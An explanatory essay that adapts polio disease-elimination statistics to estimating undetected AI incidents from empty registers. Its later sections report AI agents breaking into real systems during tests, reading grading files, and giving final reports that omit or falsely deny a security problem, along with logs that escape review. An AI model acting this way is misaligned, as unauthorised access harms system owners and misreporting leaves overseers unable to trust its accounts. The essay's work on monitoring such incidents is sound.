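# Estimating undetected AI incidents from zero reports, using disease-elimination models

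## Zero reports and the example of polio

AI incident registers are public lists of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. One of them, the AI Incident Database, collects cases mainly from the press. Suppose such a register goes two years without recording a case in which an AI model under test broke into a computer system outside the test. This could mean that no model did so, that models did and nobody noticed, or that the company running the test noticed and told no one.

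Epidemiologists face the same problem when cases of a disease stop appearing. For polio, they have built models that use the length of a period without cases to estimate the probability that the virus is gone, and the results have influenced the rules for declaring a region polio-free. Applying this reasoning to AI requires two terms. A *harm class* is one defined kind of AI incident that may or may not be occurring, such as the break-in above. A *silence* is a period of T months in which nobody reported an incident of that class.

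A report of zero incidents is meaningful only if it is clear what counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that existing definitions differ on whether to include events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database accepts these near misses, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred. A break-in that damaged nothing could therefore appear in the database without having to be reported under the Act.

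### What a zero mixes together

A raw count of incidents depends on how often the harm happens per use, how much people use the systems, and how often an incident gets observed and reported. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these three quantities in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The amount of use is the *exposure*, which might be miles driven, conversations held or agent runs. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a single incident ends up as a report. The expected number of reports is the harm rate times the exposure times p.

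Zero reports can be equally likely under very different rates of harm and reporting. Suppose there are 10 million agent runs in two years. If the harm occurs once per million runs and one incident in a hundred reaches the register, about ten incidents happen and the expected number of reports is 0.1. If the harm occurs once per 100 million runs and every incident reaches the register, the expected number of reports is also 0.1, but there was probably no incident. In both cases, the register has about a 90% chance of staying empty.

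Exposure is often the hardest of the three to measure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) contrasts self-driving cars, where regulators can divide crashes by miles, with deepfakes, where nobody has agreed whether to count files generated, people exposed or something else.

Incident reports can fall far short of the true number of incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024. From usage figures and data published by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, they estimated that about 2.4 million such conversations took place that year. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot,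 and because it takes the failure rate from a set of challenging conversations, which probably inflates the total. But even if it were a hundred times too high, there would have been 24,000 such conversations and only two entries. Most such conversations, like most polio infections, leave no visible injury, so journalists have none to write about.

### Polio and its surveillance

Polio is a viral infection that spreads mainly through contact with faeces and mostly affects children under five. In a small share of infected people, the virus attacks the nervous system and causes paralysis, usually of the legs. Vaccination campaigns have cut annual cases by more than 99% since 1988, when there were an estimated 350,000. Two of the three types of wild virus, types 2 and 3, have been declared eradicated, but type 1 still spreads in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

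*Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson, 2018) reports that, among people with no immunity, paralysis follows about 1 in 200 infections for type 1, 1 in 2,000 for type 2 and 1 in 1,000 for type 3. Reported cases can therefore be far fewer than infections. *Unraveling the Transmission Ecology of Polio*, a modelling study of the United States before and during the baby boom, estimated that there were often more than a million infections a year, compared with 2,000 to 57,000 reported cases.

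Surveillance nevertheless starts from the paralysed child, because clinics can see paralysis. Health workers look for *acute flaccid paralysis* (AFP), a sudden limp weakness, and send stool samples from each patient to a laboratory that tests them for poliovirus. Many other conditions cause the same weakness. *Acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance* reports that 99% of AFP cases in Spain between 1998 and 2015 were not polio, and that the most common diagnosis was Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

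Acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) from other causes occurs whether or not poliovirus is present, so programmes track the rate of non-polio AFP to check that districts are still looking for cases. If a district finds the usual amount of paralysis but no poliovirus, its zero is meaningful, whereas a district that finds no paralysis of any kind has probably stopped searching. The usual minimum is one non-polio AFP case a year per 100,000 children under 15.

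Even good AFP surveillance can miss *silent circulation*, the spread of the virus from person to person with no paralytic case detected. Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, note that type 3 virus resurfaced in Sudan and Chad in 2004 after no reported cases from 1997 to 2003. Gaps in surveillance probably contributed there, as they did in every other documented instance of prolonged undetected spread.

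*Environmental surveillance*, testing sewage for the virus whether or not anyone is ill, catches some of what AFP surveillance misses. The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) records zero cases of paralysis from wild polio in Karachi in 2025, as of late October. But sewage samples from the city kept testing positive, and most of the viruses in them were genetically related, which pointed to continued spread within the city.

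Polio certifiers have traditionally asked for three years without a case, a period supported by simulation studies from the 1990s onwards. According to *Polio Certification*, a page by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), those years count only if surveillance meets a set standard. In June 2022 the certification commission recommended replacing the fixed period with a flexible approach, partly because sewage testing can provide confidence sooner, according to GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria*. At its November 2025 meeting, the commission proposed guidance under which regions that are already certified would have to support the conclusions that they are free of type 1 poliovirus and that they would have detected it if it had been circulating.

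### How many infections fit behind a silence

The infection-to-case ratio can be used to calculate how likely it is that a given number of infections will produce no cases. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* treats each infection of a susceptible person as a separate trial with a fixed chance of paralysis. For type 1, the chance that n infections cause no paralysis is therefore (1 − 1/200)ⁿ. After 200 infections, the expected number of cases is one, but there is still a 37% chance of none. That chance falls below 5% only at about 600 infections.

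The same study models poor surveillance by lowering the ratio of detected cases to infections. If the system finds only half of the paralysed children, the ratio falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, which is a detection probability p of 0.0025 per infection in the terms used for AI incidents. The table gives the number of infections needed for a 95% chance of detecting at least one case.

| Virus type | Infections per paralytic case | Needed if surveillance finds every case | Needed if it finds half |
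|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 200 | about 600 | about 1,200 |
| Type 3 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| Type 2 | 2,000 | about 6,000 | about 12,000 |

The ratios are uncertain. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of Australia, gives a published range for the chance of paralysis of 0.001 to 0.01 or 0.02, with a mean near 0.005. At 0.001 the figure of 600 rises to about 3,000, and at 0.01 it drops to about 300. The calculation also covers only people with no immunity. People protected from paralysis by earlier infection or vaccination may still catch the virus and pass it on, so a partly immune population can have more infections without any reported paralysis.

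### From a silence to a probability

The figure of 600 is based on how likely it is that no cases are reported if the virus is present, but a certifier needs to know how likely it is that the virus is absent when no cases are reported. Kalkowska and colleagues criticised an earlier model of small populations for reporting how often long gaps between cases occur, which does not show a decision maker whether circulation has stopped.

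Bayes' rule connects the two. It needs a starting point, the *prior* q, which is the probability of absence assumed before taking the silence into account. It also needs the *monthly sensitivity* s, the chance that surveillance records at least one case in a month, given that the harm or infection is present at a stated level. Epidemiologists call that level the *design prevalence*, and anything below it counts as absent. If the months are independent, T silent months in a row have a probability of (1 − s)ᵀ when the harm is present. When it is absent, silence is certain, provided that the register contains no false reports. In odds form the rule is:

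odds of absence after the silence = q / (1 − q) × 1 / (1 − s)ᵀ

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the *probability of freedom*, the probability that the harm is absent or below the design prevalence.

Suppose a harm class would produce two incidents a month if present, and q is 0.5, so the starting odds of absence are 1 to 1. If p is 5%, then s is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. With the harm present, the chance of 24 months without a report would be about 8.5%, so an empty register over that period raises the odds of absence to nearly 12 to 1, a probability of freedom of 92%. If p is instead 1%, the same empty register would occur 62% of the time with the harm present. The odds of absence then reach only 1.6 to 1, a probability of freedom of 62%. If p were zero, the probability of freedom would stay at 50%.

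The formula assumes that an infection or harm class that was absent at the start stayed absent. But in 2025 the commission noted an importation of wild type 1 poliovirus into Germany, which belongs to a region certified as free of it. The *reintroduction* probability, r, is the monthly chance that an absent infection or harm class appears or returns. For AI, the release of a more capable model could cause this. Allowing for r means multiplying the probability of absence by (1 − r) each month before accounting for that month's lack of reports, so older months without reports gradually count for less.

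Polio modellers often use simulation instead. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues run many artificial epidemics, collect every period of t months without a detection, and calculate the share of those periods in which the virus was still circulating. This applies Bayes' rule by counting, and the model's assumptions about how readily transmission dies out determine the prior.

### Epidemiology applied to AI incidents

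Two groups applied epidemiological reasoning to AI incident records in 2026. Abraham and colleagues place each type of incident in one of six phases: No Evidenced Occurrence, Rare Occurrence, Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated, Endemic and Unmitigated, Endemic and Mitigated, and Rare and Mitigated. They state that the first phase means an absence of evidence and does not guarantee an absence of harm. For example, in 54% of the months they compared for self-driving cars, the press-based database had no entry while companies were filing mandatory crash reports in California.

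The framework doesn't quantify how much evidence a period without reports provides. Its only criterion for the first phase is a count of zero, so one month without reports and ten years without reports receive the same label, regardless of exposure or the quality of detection. The policy advice is also hard to reconcile with the definition. Abraham and colleagues suggest that incident types in this phase may need only passive horizon scanning. If a type is in this phase because nobody can detect it, passive scanning keeps s close to zero, and further months without reports provide almost no evidence that incidents are absent.

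Mengesha and colleagues list four problems with raw incident counts, one of which is treating sparse or missing data as an absence of harm. They propose grading the evidence. An analyst uses a direct measurement where one exists, then combinations of indirect measures, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains, which counts as a finding. This is a sound way to avoid reading too much into a zero. However, the method compares harm and exposure between two periods and requires every estimate to be above zero. It can therefore show whether a known harm is growing or shrinking relative to use, but it cannot represent the possibility that a harm is absent.

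*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers when states might relax a treaty restricting AI development, and counts an absence of incidents as weak evidence in favour. Under Bayes' rule, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a harm is absent if it would have been nearly as likely with the harm present. The paper also cautions that an absence of incidents under the restrictions may be a poor guide to what would happen without them, a problem that better detection would not solve.

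As of late 2026, nobody appears to have fitted a polio-style elimination model to AI incident records, in research papers or in forum posts. Other work applies ideas from epidemiology and population statistics to different questions. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats AI as something to measure in population health studies, alongside diet and screen time. The most similar work, Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from every log, using the overlap between several incomplete logs. This method needs records to compare, so it cannot start from zero reports.

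## Three claims that a zero might support

An empty register can be evidence for three different claims about a harm class. *Absence* means that the harm does not occur, perhaps because it cannot. *Rarity* means that it occurs less often than a stated rate, such as once per million agent runs. *No missed incidents* means that every incident so far has been reported, so if the register is empty, no incident has happened yet.

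Different decisions depend on different claims. A company that wants to remove a safeguard needs to know that the harm is absent or very rare, and will stay that way. Someone looking for victims to compensate or a hospital network to repair needs to know about missed incidents.

One claim can be true while another is false. Suppose models under test break into an outside system once per 10 million runs. The harm is then rarer than once per million runs, but it is not absent, and a billion runs would produce about 100 break-ins. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies the number of queries by the chance of failure to estimate expected failures in deployment from test results. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic have forecast that severe behaviours too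 rare to stand out in evaluation may matter at the query volumes of a deployed model.

A harm can also be common even if no incidents have been missed. If a new model breaks out in 1 run out of 100 on average and its developer has run it only 20 times, there is an 82% chance that it has not broken out yet. And a harm can be absent today even if incidents were missed in the past. Models might have broken out unnoticed for a year, until the company disconnected its test machines from the internet for some other reason. Polio can likewise spread silently for a while and then die out. Absence guarantees the other two claims only if the harm was absent for the whole period.

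### Rarity and the design prevalence

A claim that something is rare needs a threshold, which in disease surveillance is the design prevalence. A country that counts as "free from infection" may therefore still have some infections.

The threshold has no natural value. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, modelled polio surveillance in Nigeria and found no firm evidence on how much infection is enough to sustain transmission. For practical reasons, they chose one infection per 100,000 children in any of the country's 774 local government areas. The threshold had to be well below 1 in 2,000 because so few infections cause symptoms, and it had to be cautious because declaring elimination too early would do great damage. Earlier polio studies took their threshold from the global target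 for paralysis cases, and a study of dengue fever used a single case in the entire population. The choice of threshold can change the conclusion. About a year before the virus reappeared in Nigeria, the model gave high confidence that it was gone when the threshold was set ten times higher.

For an AI harm class, the design prevalence is a rate per unit of exposure, such as one break-in per million agent runs. It also depends on what counts as the harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* recalculated its failure rates under three increasingly broad definitions. The first counted only harmful answers, the second added any other answer that was not a refusal, and the third added gibberish. A claim that failures are rarer than one in a thousand could be true under the narrowest definition but false under the broadest.

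The idea is also difficult to apply to AI because a low failure rate does not make it likely that failures will stop. Poliovirus needs a chain of infections to survive, so it will probably die out once prevalence is low enough. A software failure does not depend on earlier failures in this way, so it can keep happening once per 10 million runs for as long as people use the system.

### The rule of three

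The simplest way to support a claim of rarity with a zero is to calculate an upper limit on the rate. Suppose that n independent trials produce no event, and that each trial has a chance x of producing one. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is then (1 − x)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of x at which this chance is 5%, because at any higher rate, n trials would produce no events less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05 gives x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

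Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this shortcut the *rule of three* in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). It is accurate even for fairly small samples. With 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 14%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, so the smaller series showed very little about safety.

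The rule also explains a well-known figure for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. In a study by the research organisation RAND, this is how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they match human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares RAND's results with Bayesian ones and finds that the required mileage depends heavily on the prior.

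These examples assume that someone notices every event. If only a share p of incidents is reported, each trial produces a report with chance xp, and the upper limit becomes 3/(np). The formula that Nightingale and colleagues use for polio surveillance leads to the same correction. Suppose each of N children is infected with probability D, the design prevalence, and surveillance detects each infection with probability p. The chance of at least one detection is 1 − (1 − D × p)ᴺ. Setting this to 95% and solving for D gives about 3/(Np). Even if surveillance found every paralysed child, it would have to cover 60 million children to rule out a type 1 polio prevalence of one in 100,000 in a single round. At that prevalence, about 600 of them would be infected, the same number calculated earlier.

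In the earlier illustrative example of 10 million agent runs with no reports, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3 per 10 million runs if detection is perfect and 3 per 100,000 if p is 1%. The upper limit on the expected number of incidents is 3/p regardless of the number of runs, which gives 3 incidents with perfect detection and 300 if p is 1%. More use of a system therefore lowers the limit on the rate but not the limit on the number of people harmed.

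For some harm classes, this limit is too high to be useful. Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues for chatbots and self-harm in 2024 imply about one database entry per 1.2 million harmful conversations. At that detection rate, a year with no entries would still have been compatible with about 3.6 million such conversations. If nobody can put a lower bound on p, zero reports set no upper limit on the number of incidents.

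Another weakness of the rule of three is that it ignores everything known beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent, although there was little reason to think the new one was so dangerous. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with a mean equal to the old risk and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, there is a 95% chance that it is below 0.11%.

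Choosing a "noninformative" prior, meant to assume nothing, does not solve the problem. Statisticians use several such priors, which usually give similar answers when there are many events but not when there are none. For the 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues found that the 95% limit could range from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. The uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, nearly reproduces the rule of three, but it also assigns a 50% probability, before any data are seen, to the new agent harming more than half of all patients.

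### Why silence reveals little about missed incidents

How much we can infer about missed incidents from a period without reports depends on how much we already know about the incident rate. Suppose that incidents happen at random at a steady rate of λ per month, so that the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Each incident has a chance p of being reported, regardless of whether the others are. Splitting the incidents this way is called *Poisson thinning*. Over T months, the expected number of reported incidents is pλT and the expected number of missed incidents is (1 − p)λT, and the two counts are independent of each other.

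Independence has a surprising consequence. If λ is known to be two a month and p is 5%, then 24 months should produce 2.4 reports and 45.6 missed incidents. If there turn out to be no reports, the expected number of missed incidents is still 45.6. Only the reported incidents failed to appear, and their number has no bearing on the rest. (If it were the total that was known, say 48 incidents, an empty register would mean that all 48 were missed.)

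Zero reports are therefore evidence about missed incidents only because they are evidence about the rate. If λ is uncertain, zero reports make low values more likely, and a low rate produces fewer incidents, both reported and missed. Calculating the size of this effect requires a prior for λ. A convenient choice is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/b incidents per month, and using it is roughly like having already seen a incidents in b months. Smaller values of a put more of the probability near zero.

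After T months without a report, the updated distribution is again a gamma, with the same value of a and with b increased to b + pT. So 24 months without a report count as 1.2 months of perfect observation if p is 5%, and as 19.2 months if p is 80%.

For any given λ, the chance that there are no missed incidents is e^(−(1 − p)λT). Averaging this over the updated gamma distribution gives:

chance of no missed incidents, given silence = ((b + pT) / (b + T))ᵃ

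As T grows, b matters less and the result falls towards pᵃ, so no length of silence can make it certain that no incidents were missed. If a is 1 and p is 5%, the chance that none were missed falls towards 5%. A longer silence lowers the estimated rate but adds months in which incidents could have gone unnoticed, so the expected number of missed incidents levels off towards a(1 − p)/p, which is 19 in this example.

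*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes a similar result that the philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1918. Suppose a population has n members, every possible number of members with some property is equally likely beforehand, and all m members in a sample have it. The probability that all n have it is then (m + 1)/(n + 1). If an inspector reads 5% of a company's transcripts and finds no break-in, this prior gives a probability of only about 5% that the whole collection contains none. The statistician Harold Jeffreys thought the result "preposterous", since it would mean that nobody could become confident of a general law without checking almost every case.

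### A worked example with all three claims

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch avoided Broad's result by giving the general law itself some probability at the start. Here, that means giving the harm class a probability q of being absent, in which case its rate is exactly zero. For illustration, suppose q is 0.5. If the harm class is present, its rate follows a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 12 months, which has a mean of one incident a year. The register receives no reports for 24 months.

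Before anyone looks at the register, the chance that no incident occurred in those months is 66.7%. That is the 50% chance that the harm class is absent plus a 16.7% chance that it is present but produced no incidents. The 16.7% is half of 12/(12 + 24), or one third, which is the chance of no incidents if the class is present. Finding no reports changes the probabilities as follows.

| Claim | Before looking | After silence, p = 5% | After silence, p = 80% |
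|---|---|---|---|
| The harm class is absent | 50% | 52.4% | 72.2% |
| Its rate is below one incident a year | 81.6% | 84.1% | 97.9% |
| No incident occurred, so none was missed | 66.7% | 69.8% | 96.3% |

With p at 5%, a register would have a 91% chance of staying empty for two years even if the harm class were present, so an empty register is barely evidence that the class is absent. Nearly all of the 69.8% probability that there are no missed incidents comes from the prior.

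With p at 80%, a zero supports some of the claims better than others. A regulator could be quite confident that there are no missed incidents and that the harm occurs less than once a year, but there would still be a 28% chance that the harm class is present. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about harm classes that are present but have not had time to cause an incident.

A longer silence does not strengthen every claim. If p is 5% and the silence lasts ten years, the probability of absence rises to 60%, but the chance of no missed incidents falls from 69.8% to 65.5%. That chance eventually rises again, because a long enough silence makes absence nearly certain.

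### When to give absence a probability of its own

One objection is that the prior probability placed on "exactly absent" determines the result. A smooth distribution such as the gamma assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero, and this stays true however long no reports arrive. All the probability of absence in the table therefore comes from setting q at 0.5.

For the claim of absence, the objection is largely right. If q is 0.1 instead, the probability of absence after the silence is 10.9% with p at 5% and 22.4% with p at 80%. But whatever the value of q, the silence multiplies the odds of absence by 1.1 when detection is poor and by 2.6 when it is good. Statisticians call this multiplier the *Bayes factor*. If an analyst reports it separately from q, readers can apply it to their own value of q.

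The claim of no missed incidents is less sensitive to q when detection is good. With p at 80%, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the chance of no missed incidents only from 96.3% to 89.7%. With p at 5%, the same change in q reduces it from 69.8% to 43.6%.

Besides the lump, the analyst's assumption about how large the rate would be if it weren't zero also matters. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane considered a rate that has a probability k of being exactly zero and is otherwise equally likely to take any value up to 1. After n clean trials, the probability that the rate is zero is (n + 1)k/(nk + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows, however small k is. With k at 1%, 10,000 clean trials raise the probability of absence to 99%. But this result depends on an implausible alternative, in which most of the possible rates are so high that the harm would have shown up at once. If the rate, when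 it isn't zero, is equally likely to take any value below 1 in 10,000, the same clean trials raise the probability of absence from 1% to only about 1.6%. An analyst can therefore make absence look likely without changing the lump, by assuming that the harm would be frequent if it existed.

One response is to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then assume the worst case consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) does this for safety-critical software, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. An assessor gives probabilities for a few ranges of the failure rate, and the method finds the least favourable prior that agrees with them. This prior tends to put probability on intermediate rates, because very low rates barely worsen the forecast and the record of successful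 operation has already made very high ones unlikely.

Salako and Muhammad calculate the chance of future operation without failure, but the same approach works for missed incidents. Suppose an analyst is willing to state q and p but nothing about how often the harm would occur if present. The chance of no missed incidents after a silence of any length is then at least:

| Detection probability | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
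|---|---|---|
| p = 5% | 13% | 56% |
| p = 80% | 78% | 94% |

With poor detection, these minimums are only slightly above q, and the objection succeeds because the conclusion adds little to the starting assumption. With good detection, even someone who initially thought the harm class was probably present should accept that there are probably no missed incidents. The calculation still assumes that incidents are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected such worst-case results.

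Winkler and colleagues object to any use of worst-case assumptions. They argue that analysts should be "candid" and report everything they know about a rate, because an assumption that is cautious for one purpose can be reckless for another. Their example is Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the false-alarm rate is set at the cautious upper limit given by the rule of three, the chance that Casey was ill is below 2%. With their best estimate of the rate, it is about 5%. The cautious figure would have made her parents and doctors less worried than they should have been. A company could make the same mistake when its monitoring system raises its first alarm about a break-in, by assuming a high false-alarm rate to be safe and then dismissing a real incident.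 Salako and Muhammad agree that a prior that is cautious for one claim need not be cautious for another. The minimums in the table are therefore useful for checking a claim of no missed incidents, but they are not estimates to use in other calculations.

A lump of prior probability on a rate of exactly zero is justified when there is a mechanism that would make the rate exactly zero. Haldane had a comparable mechanism for a rate of one half in his work on the plant *Primula sinensis*, which has 12 pairs of chromosomes. Two genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently, so exactly half of the offspring should show a new combination of traits. Two randomly chosen genes are on different chromosomes in 11 out of 12 cases, so Haldane put a lump of 11/12 on a rate of exactly one half. In his example, 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations, which reduced the probability of the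 lump to 2.8%. The data could count against Haldane's lump, so its large size did not decide the result. Zero reports can never count against the claim that there were no incidents, so a lump on that claim needs stronger support from elsewhere.

Biology supports the claim of a zero rate for polio. Once the last chain of infection ends, no wild virus is left to infect anyone, so the rate is zero until someone brings the virus back. Software engineers have a comparable argument. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) reviews the idea that some programs are "possibly perfect", meaning that an assessor can assign a probability to their having no faults. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can justify a high probability.

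Some AI harm classes allow a similar argument. If a test machine has no physical connection to any network, a model running on it cannot break into an outside system over the internet. q should then reflect how carefully someone has checked the isolation, and it applies only while the isolation lasts. A lump is much harder to justify when the only barrier is that developers have trained the model not to do something. Training may make the behaviour extremely rare, but it gives no reason for the rate to be exactly zero. In such cases, q should be close to zero, and analysts should use the absence of reports to estimate how rare the harm is and how many incidents there could have been.

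## The chance that an incident is noticed

The examples so far assumed a detection probability p of 1%, 5% or 80%. Nobody can measure p by counting reports, because the count leaves out unreported incidents. Epidemiologists instead split detection into steps, estimate the chance that a case passes each one, and multiply the results.

### Scenario trees

The method comes from animal health. A country that exports cattle may have to show that its herds are free of a disease, using evidence such as blood surveys, meat inspections and farmers' calls to vets. Analysts could already calculate the strength of a representative survey, but they assessed mixed evidence only qualitatively. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) quantified mixed evidence with *scenario trees*, which set out every route by which surveillance could detect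 one infected animal.

The probability of passing each step on a route is conditional on passing the steps before it. A laboratory's success rate, for example, applies only to samples that have been collected and arrive in good condition. The product of these conditional probabilities is exactly the chance of passing all the steps.

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of node in a tree. Category nodes divide the animals or people into groups with different risks, an infection node applies the design prevalence, and detection nodes give the chance of passing each test on the way to detection. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch, then adds the results for the branches that end in a detection.

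The branches matter when surveillance covers some groups better than others. Australia's surveillance for acute flaccid paralysis, a sign of poliovirus infection, covers only children under 15. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* estimated its monthly sensitivity at 8.2% for a design prevalence of 1 in 100,000, assuming people of all ages are equally likely to catch the virus. The estimate rises to 13.8% if young children are more likely to catch it, because more infections then occur in the group under surveillance.

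The method works only if every final result is negative and the system produces no false positives. The second condition is reasonable for livestock diseases, since vets investigate each positive test until they confirm or dismiss it. Meletis and colleagues call scenario trees the current reference method for showing freedom from infection. In *The use of scenario tree models in support of animal health surveillance*, Delalay, Farra and colleagues found 67 projects covering 40 animal diseases. Many left out information needed to interpret or reproduce the result, and misconceptions about sensitivity were common.

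### The steps from a polio infection to a detection

The polio model by Nightingale and colleagues has four steps between an infection and a positive result from AFP surveillance.

| Step | Probability (95% range) | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The infection causes paralysis | 0.005 (0.004–0.006) | Published research |
| The health system learns of the case | 0.9 (0.6–0.99) | An assumption, adjusted by each district's AFP reporting rate |
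| Health workers collect adequate stool samples | Varies by district | The district's AFP cases over the previous 12 months |
| The laboratory finds the virus | 0.97 (0.95–1.00) | Published research |

"Adequate" means two samples, taken more than 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, that reach the laboratory in good condition. In a district that gets adequate samples for 95% of cases, the chance of detecting one infection is 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 1 in 240, and the first factor, 0.005, accounts for almost all of the reduction.

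Australia lost far more at the third step. Between 2000 and 2005, health workers collected adequate stool samples from only 29% of notified cases, against a target of 80%. Specialists with advanced diagnostic equipment could often find another cause of the paralysis, which probably made a stool test seem unnecessary. If every state had met the targets for notification and sampling, the monthly sensitivity would have been 23.8% instead of 8.2%.

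Nightingale and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting at least one infection in a district with the formula behind the earlier upper limits, 1 − (1 − D × p)ᴺ, where D is the design prevalence, p is the chance of detecting a given infection, and N is the number of children. An illustrative district with 150,000 children and a design prevalence of 1 in 100,000 would have 1.5 infections on average. Surveillance that detects 1 in 240 infections would have about a 0.6% chance of finding any of them in a month.

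Sewage testing can find the virus even if nobody is paralysed. An infected person must live in the area that drains to a sampling site and must be shedding virus when someone takes a sample. The sample must then be good enough to test, and the laboratory must find the virus in it, which Nightingale and colleagues give a probability of 0.9. The weak point is coverage, because on average only about 3% of a Nigerian district's population lived within 5 km of an active site between 2014 and 2016.

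If two surveillance streams are independent, the chance that both miss the virus is the product of their separate chances of missing it. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, their combined sensitivity is therefore 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂). Streams with monthly sensitivities of 6% and 4% would have a combined sensitivity of 9.8%.

Treating the two streams as independent is partly reasonable for polio, because so few infections cause paralysis that the streams rarely detect the same person. But a single cause can weaken both. Armed conflict, for example, can keep health workers and sewage samplers out of the same area. Nightingale and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.28 between the two streams' estimated sensitivities across districts and months. They judged that accounting for this correlation might slightly lengthen the wait before declaring elimination but would not change their conclusions.

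A stronger overlap would reduce detection much more. Suppose each of two streams works perfectly in half of a country's districts and not at all in the rest. Together they reach 75% of districts if their coverage is unrelated, but only 50% if they cover the same half. In the second case, a virus confined to the other half could circulate for years without detection.

### The steps from an AI incident to its recognition

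A matching tree for AI has four steps before anyone recognises an incident. A record of the event must exist, someone or something must examine it, the examiner must see the event as harmful, and someone must identify AI as a cause. Each step has failed in documented cases. Reporting comes afterwards and can fail separately.

The usual record of an AI agent's work is its trajectory, a log of its messages and actions. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that a trajectory contains only what the agent reports about itself. The paper's monitoring system instead records the system calls and network traffic of every process that the agent starts. Among runs that passed all their tests, the system found unrelated activity in 18% and found that the agent had read the grading files in 7%.

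Some records also become harder to find. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that can delegate work to sub-agents. One of OpenClaw's clean-up settings deletes a sub-agent's entry from the list of sessions. The transcript often remains on disk, but a reviewer working from the list would not know to look for it.

An incident can be fully recorded and still go unnoticed until someone examines the record. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Willison (2026), the earliest dated from April, and the company checked its logs only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its search had missed.

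The result also depends on which record the examiner reads. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed agents in projects containing a file that a program would load instead of the software module it needed. The code in that file ran in 62 trials. The agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13 of these, although their full trajectories showed awareness of a risk in 46. One agent reported that the file had never run, but independent logs showed 19 runs.

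Harm is hard to recognise when the harmful act resembles the assigned task. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that some behaviour is abnormal only relative to what the agent was supposed to do. In its tests, Anthropic asked Claude to attack the systems of made-up companies, so an attack on a real company could look like part of the exercise in a transcript.

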